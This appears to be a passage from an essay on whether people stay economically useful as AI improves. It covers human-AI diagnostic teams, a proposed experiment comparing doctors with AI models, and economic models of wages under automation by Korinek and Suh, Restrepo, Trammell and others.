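A person who improves one AI's estimates may still be replaceable by another AI. In the formula above, adding a second model as accurate as the first, with an error correlation of 0.6, would cut the error variance by 20%. That is as much as the nurse with unrelated errors could achieve, and the second model might cost a few pence.

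Wu and colleagues found that when one model reviewed medical advice from another company's model, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when models reviewed their own work. Models from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

*Modeling the Centaur* goes further by replacing both human roles in a chess team with software, which supplies the human-like moves and decides when to use them. The "human" player is Maia, a program that imitates how people play, and its partner is Leela, a much stronger program that taught itself. The researchers found a large potential gain from combining the two. They also trained a network to choose between the partners, and it chose better than a chess expert did.

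A person can still add something when there are already two models. If the nurse's errors are unrelated to those of both models, adding her estimate cuts the remaining error variance by another sixth. Her advantage disappears only if the models can also get the information that makes her errors different from theirs.

### Reasons to involve people that do not depend on accuracy

A hospital may want a doctor involved even if she doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate. One reason is responsibility. Sánchez notes that when a licensed doctor makes a decision, an identifiable person is responsible for it, while responsibility for an AI's decision is spread across its developer, the hospital and whoever used it. A patient who is harmed may want someone who has to explain what happened and can lose the right to practise.

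Another reason is consent. Suppose one cancer treatment gives a patient a better chance of surviving ten years, and another lets her keep working. Even if an AI predicted both outcomes perfectly, the choice would still be hers. She may also want to discuss it with a person, or refuse to let a machine decide anything about her care.

Neither reason requires a doctor to have the final say over the diagnosis. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors with the final say got 36 fewer answers right than the AI alone, a difference of about five percentage points. Where AI is reliably better, a hospital could leave the diagnosis to it and have a doctor explain the options, obtain consent and take responsibility for the decision to use AI. Blaming her for individual mistakes she could not realistically have detected would only appear to satisfy the demand for responsibility.

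People can also serve as a backup if the AI fails, but only if they keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of colonoscopies in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI use did cause it, hospitals that want human backups will have to let doctors practise without AI, even when AI would do better.

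### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The deciding experiment would use real patients whose illness is unclear at first but becomes known within a few months. A doctor would examine each patient and record a diagnosis, with a level of confidence, before seeing any advice. Two current AI models from different companies would separately record theirs from the patient's records. Researchers would then compare the accuracy of four methods:

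1. The better AI model alone.
2. Both models, combined by a formula whose weights come from earlier patients.
3. The same kind of formula with the doctor's own diagnosis added.
4. A doctor who sees both models' answers and has the final say.

If the third method beat the second, doctors would have information or judgement that the machines lacked. If the fourth also beat the second, doctors could use that advantage to make better decisions themselves. If only the third beat the second, doctors would have something to add but would be overruling the machines at the wrong times. If neither the third nor the fourth beat the better of the first two, doctors and machines would gain nothing by working together on this task.

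The first three methods need only recorded answers, so no patient would have to accept treatment from an AI alone. To reliably detect an improvement from 90% to 92%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients per method if each method were tested on different patients, or fewer if all four were tested on the same ones. They would also have to follow up patients whom only the person or only the AI judged to be ill, to find out which was right.

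Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the doctors' contribution was disappearing, as that of human players seems to have done in chess. Researchers could also let the AI question patients and watch the examination through a camera. If adding doctors then no longer improved the results, their advantage would have come from being in the room. If doctors still improved the results, they would be noticing or understanding something that the AI missed in the same evidence.

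## Whether people stay useful if AI outdoes them at everything

Even if the experiment found that doctors added nothing to what the machines could do, and similar experiments found the same in every other job, employers might still have a reason to hire people. An AI that spends an hour on one job can't spend that hour on another, so it can make sense to leave some work to somebody who is worse at it.

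### Comparative advantage

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, uses comparative advantage to argue that people needn't fear machines that are better at everything. He imagines Betty, who can grow ten carrots or five bananas, and Adam, who can grow eight carrots or two bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up four. Adam therefore has the comparative advantage in carrots, so he should grow them while Betty grows more bananas.

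Adam fares well here because he is nearly as good at carrots as Betty. Now suppose an AI instance (one running copy of a model) can make 100 units of A or 100 of B in an hour, while a person can make one unit of A or five of B. For each unit of B, the AI gives up one unit of A but the person gives up only a fifth of one, so the person should make B. But the AI could make those five units of B in three minutes, so nobody will pay more for the person's hour than for one twentieth of an instance-hour.

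| Cost of an instance-hour | Most a person can earn in an hour making B | Most a person can earn in an hour making A |
|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | $50 | $10 |
| **$2** | 10 cents | 2 cents |

Comparative advantage tells the person which job pays better. Whether that job pays enough to live on depends on how scarce computing power is.

A wage of ten cents an hour might still buy more than a person could make alone. If competition pushes prices down to the AI's costs, a unit of A or B costs two cents when an instance-hour costs $2, so an hour's pay buys five units of A. The person could have made only one in that time. But land doesn't get cheaper along with human work and the things AI makes. If the owner of a data centre will pay more for a field than a farmer can, food may get more expensive while the wage stays at ten cents. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes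 this argument about any essential input that investment can't quickly expand.

Simple examples like these also leave out the time it takes to deal with a worker. If the AI had to spend more than three minutes explaining the job and checking the results, the person's hour of work would take up more of the AI's time than it saved, even if she worked for free. So even the guarantee of a role holds only when dealing with people takes little enough time.

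The blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, provided that something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. That limit could be a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use, and he favours some such restrictions. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* objects that an argument that needs government intervention is no longer an argument from comparative advantage. That seems right about the restrictions, but a shortage of computing power would protect wages without any law while it lasted.

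### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so too little of any one of them limits total output.

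Wages then depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation. Automation crowds people into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay, while investment in machines makes those tasks more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people do the same tasks as machines and are paid only what a machine would cost.

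The paper's formula and starting values are enough to calculate some examples. Wages and output start at 100, and "capital" means machines and everything else people can build more of.

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Wage | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **61%** | Starting level | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| **70%** | Starting level | 83 | 119 | 46% |
| **82%** | Starting level | 36 | 131 | 18% |
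| **82%** | Doubled | 103 | 222 | 30% |
| **100%** | Doubled | 36 | 239 | 10% |

Doubling the capital restores wages when 18% of tasks still need people. It doesn't raise wages once machines can do everything, because another machine then replaces a worker just as well as it helps one.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the ordinary one, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise almost in step with output, at about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, as might happen if AI mastered office work but not plumbing. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches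 up.

These results depend on what else is scarce. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the ordinary scenario. But if machines also automate research, better technology can raise wages after labour has stopped being scarce. Korinek and Suh study these two effects separately and don't say which would be larger.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

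Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work given enough computing, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay at a fixed level without slowing growth. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, and he suggests that crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

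AI eventually does some of every bottleneck task, although people may still work beside it. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if AI left some bottleneck tasks entirely to them, as Betty leaves some work to Adam, those tasks would limit total output as AI's own output grew. It would then be worth putting computing power into those tasks too.

If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skill, output in Restrepo's model eventually becomes

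*Y* = *k*(*Q* + *cH*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* the number of workers, *c* the computing power needed to replace one worker, and *k* the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns *kc*, the value of the computing power that she saves. Labour's share of income is *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*). If *cH* is 100 and *Q* is also 100, workers get half of all income. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they get 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

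Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone needs land or other resources that the AI economy also wants. Even then, he expects the combined income from labour and such resources to rise. But workers who own none of those resources might not benefit, and a higher total doesn't protect any particular worker. If the pace of automation depends on breakthroughs in AI, a worker's wage drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skill could do.

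How far away this is depends on *c*. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform 10²¹. That would be enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But a machine can do a brain's work without imitating a brain, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic, so *c* may be far smaller for most jobs.

Pay can rise while labour's share falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds both in its main case, where AI substitutes for labour only moderately well. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, look only as far as 2030. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, and almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.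 Output has to grow by a third to keep total pay from falling when labour's share drops that much, which takes about two years at the scenario's growth rate of 15%. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and hardly changes unemployment.

### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. Pulling carts was still what they did best after the motor lorry arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

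*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people differ from horses in three ways: they are harder to replace, they can use new technology to do more, and they own the AI and will spend the gains on things that other people make. The first two differences matter a great deal today but mostly disappear if AI is better at everything, since it can also use the new tools better. As for the third, the owners of AI might prefer to spend their money on what AI makes.

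Ownership also affects whether people could live without useful work. Unlike a horse, which had no savings or vote, a person whose work no longer covered her keep could live on shares or a public pension, if she had them and could keep them. Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" casts doubt on that condition. Even if it held, her income would be protected without her work becoming useful.

### Work that people want from people

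Some work may keep its value because a person does it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the "relational sector" and thinks that a desire for exclusivity and status will draw spending towards it. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how large its share could become even if people care about it only a little. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

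*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and *L* the amount of human work, such as live music. Machine-made goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one. Suppose *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to her.

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
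| **1** | 9% |
| **5** | 52% |
| **10** | 99% |

Once a person has nearly all the machine-made goods she could want, more of them are worth almost nothing to her, but she still enjoys a concert as much as ever.

Trammell doesn't think this will happen. He argues that using human work takes customers' time as well as their money. If a machine can provide a much better evening than a concert can, people may stay away even if the concert is free, just as few commuters would accept a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse. People also keep inventing new things to want. Coca-Cola's maker can restrict the supply of its original drink, but that drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies developed so many alternatives. Other things stay scarce besides human work, including natural beaches and perhaps weapons, since governments may never feel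 that they have enough while their rivals are buying more.

The evidence so far is mixed. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) finds that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods and services that need a lot of labour. Labour's share of income has still fallen in recent decades, although this pattern suggests it might rise if everyone got richer. According to Trammell, Hubmer attributes the fall to technology repeatedly creating new uses for capital. The arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of the American economy.

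Nursing and teaching are much larger, and people may care more about who does them. Restrepo doubts that even this would last, because enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just because it wasn't human. Probably few would, but parents might still want a person to sit with the child, which would leave some work for nurses but little for doctors.

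The comparison with horses weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. People kept horses that they enjoyed, and they will surely keep paying for some human company, but affection saved only a small part of the horse population. People do have one advantage over horses, since their customers are also people.

#### Jobs that the law reserves for people

A society can insist that a person answer for a court's verdict or a surgeon's decision. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, that people may keep for themselves after machines can do it. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even when full automation was possible. But Korinek and Suh also warn that reserving these jobs for people may become hard to defend. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, a defendant could reasonably object to a human one.

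Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can pass laws to protect their work, such as by requiring a person to take legal responsibility for a decision. But that may not require many people. If a doctor who used to make ten decisions a day now signs a hundred that an AI has made, hospitals need a tenth as many doctors unless they treat more patients. The law could also make the AI's developer pay for mistakes, as manufacturers often do for faulty products, and then nobody would have to sign.

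#### Tasks that hold up everything else

When machines can do nine of the ten steps in a process, the remaining step can become very valuable. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get from the station to the customer's door, but lorries later took over that stretch.

High pay for the last human step gives engineers a reason to automate it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for any task whose results a machine can measure will fall towards the cost of computing. Pay for other tasks rises with the economy, but it can fall just as far once somebody finds a way to measure their results. People therefore benefit from being a bottleneck only while AI can't do the task. If AI were better at everything, the only bottlenecks left would be tasks that people reserve for humans by law or by preference.

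### How long AI stays a complement

AI can continue to complement human labour for a time after it becomes better than people at every task. While there is too little computing power to do everything, people still do some of the work, and adding more AI can make that work more valuable. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout such a transition if more computing in one part of the economy raises the value of labour in others.

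In his model, this stage ends when AI does some of every bottleneck task. Output is then the sum of what computing power and people contribute, as in the formula above, so more AI no longer changes what an extra hour of human work adds. By the strict definition, AI is no longer a complement to human work, but it isn't a substitute either. Wages stay flat while the rest of the economy grows.

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) think the transition may depend less on individual skill than on how well AI systems work together. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*), which penalises weakness in either skill. The coder or the writer alone gets 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both gets 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would beat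 either of them working alone, but not the team. An AI that scored 6 at both would beat the team, despite being worse than the coder at coding.

A third kind of worker scores only 1 at both skills but is very good at getting others to work together. She would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because she makes everyone else more productive. A person who was worse than AI at every individual task could be useful in the same way, as long as AI systems coordinated badly.

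They often do. The paper cites tests in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, for reasons such as losing information when one agent handed work to another. Some of those tests date from 2025, and nothing suggests that the weakness is permanent. Copies of one model can share everything they know, and they don't have careers of their own to look after. In the example's formula, the best size for a firm is

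*m* = 1.75/(1 − *q*) − 1,

where *q* measures how well its members coordinate. At 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 or above a bigger firm always produces more per worker. AI firms could then grow very large and suddenly outcompete firms run by people. Imas, Koh and Legg work at Google DeepMind and present this as a consequence of their assumptions, not a forecast. Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

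### Whether specialised systems would preserve human work

A network that flags weak hearts complements cardiologists because flagging is all it does. If developers built only systems like this, each excellent at one thing, people would still have all the other work to do. So a society that wanted AI to keep complementing people might choose to build specialised systems instead of general ones.

Making AI systems narrow would not be enough to keep people useful. A hospital could buy one system to read ECGs, another to read scans and a third to plan treatment, and together they would do much of the cardiologist's job. The Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would produce such specialist systems on demand. The cardiologist still has work because nobody has built the other two systems, or because the three can't work together without her. To keep people useful,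 society would have to leave some jobs without a specialist system, and that choice is harder to maintain than a choice between narrow and general AI.

Competition makes it hard to hold back from replacing people with AI. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes robots that could do any job at a twentieth of the cost of a person, so that every company would have to use them or go out of business. This conclusion depends on robots being plentiful and customers not caring who does the work, but where both are true it is hard to avoid. A country that held back could likewise lose its industries to one that didn't. An agreement between countries to hold back would have to cover software that anyone can copy, including software that turns a general model into a specialist and back.

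Specialised systems have commercial advantages. Goldfeder and colleagues expect them to be more efficient, and a small network that only reads ECGs should cost less to run than a general model. Specialised systems are also easier to check, because a hospital can measure how often an ECG network is wrong, whereas nobody can test everything a general system might do. A regulator or an insurer may therefore accept the narrow system years earlier.

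However, the low cost of specialised systems favours their use over general ones more than it protects workers. If a specialised system does a task for a tenth of what a general one would cost, the most that a person can earn for that task falls by nine tenths. Easy checking has a similar drawback, because a hospital that can prove a system reliable has less reason to keep a doctor watching it. Both advantages help people only if people still do the tasks around the specialised system.

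None of these models compares specialised AI with general AI. The closest is an extension by Korinek and Suh in which a government can slow automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the scenario where AGI would arrive after 20 years, the government does nothing until year 14, then keeps machines from doing some of the tasks they could do, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. With the paper's parameter values, this policy still lets machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, nine times the pace of the ordinary scenario.

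Restricting automation reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. Once an unrestricted economy would produce 20 times as much as the restricted one, 5% of its output would equal the restricted economy's entire output. Workers would then be better off with full automation and a modest tax on it, provided they still had the power to collect the tax. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource. People who don't trust such promises have a reason to prefer the restricted economy for a while, even though it is poorer.

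Limiting AI's role would be easiest where the buyer answers to the public and foreign rivals can't take the work. A government can require a human judge in every criminal trial without losing the trials to another country, and a public health service can decide that its ECG network will only ever flag patients. A software company that made a similar promise could lose its customers to a competitor within a year.
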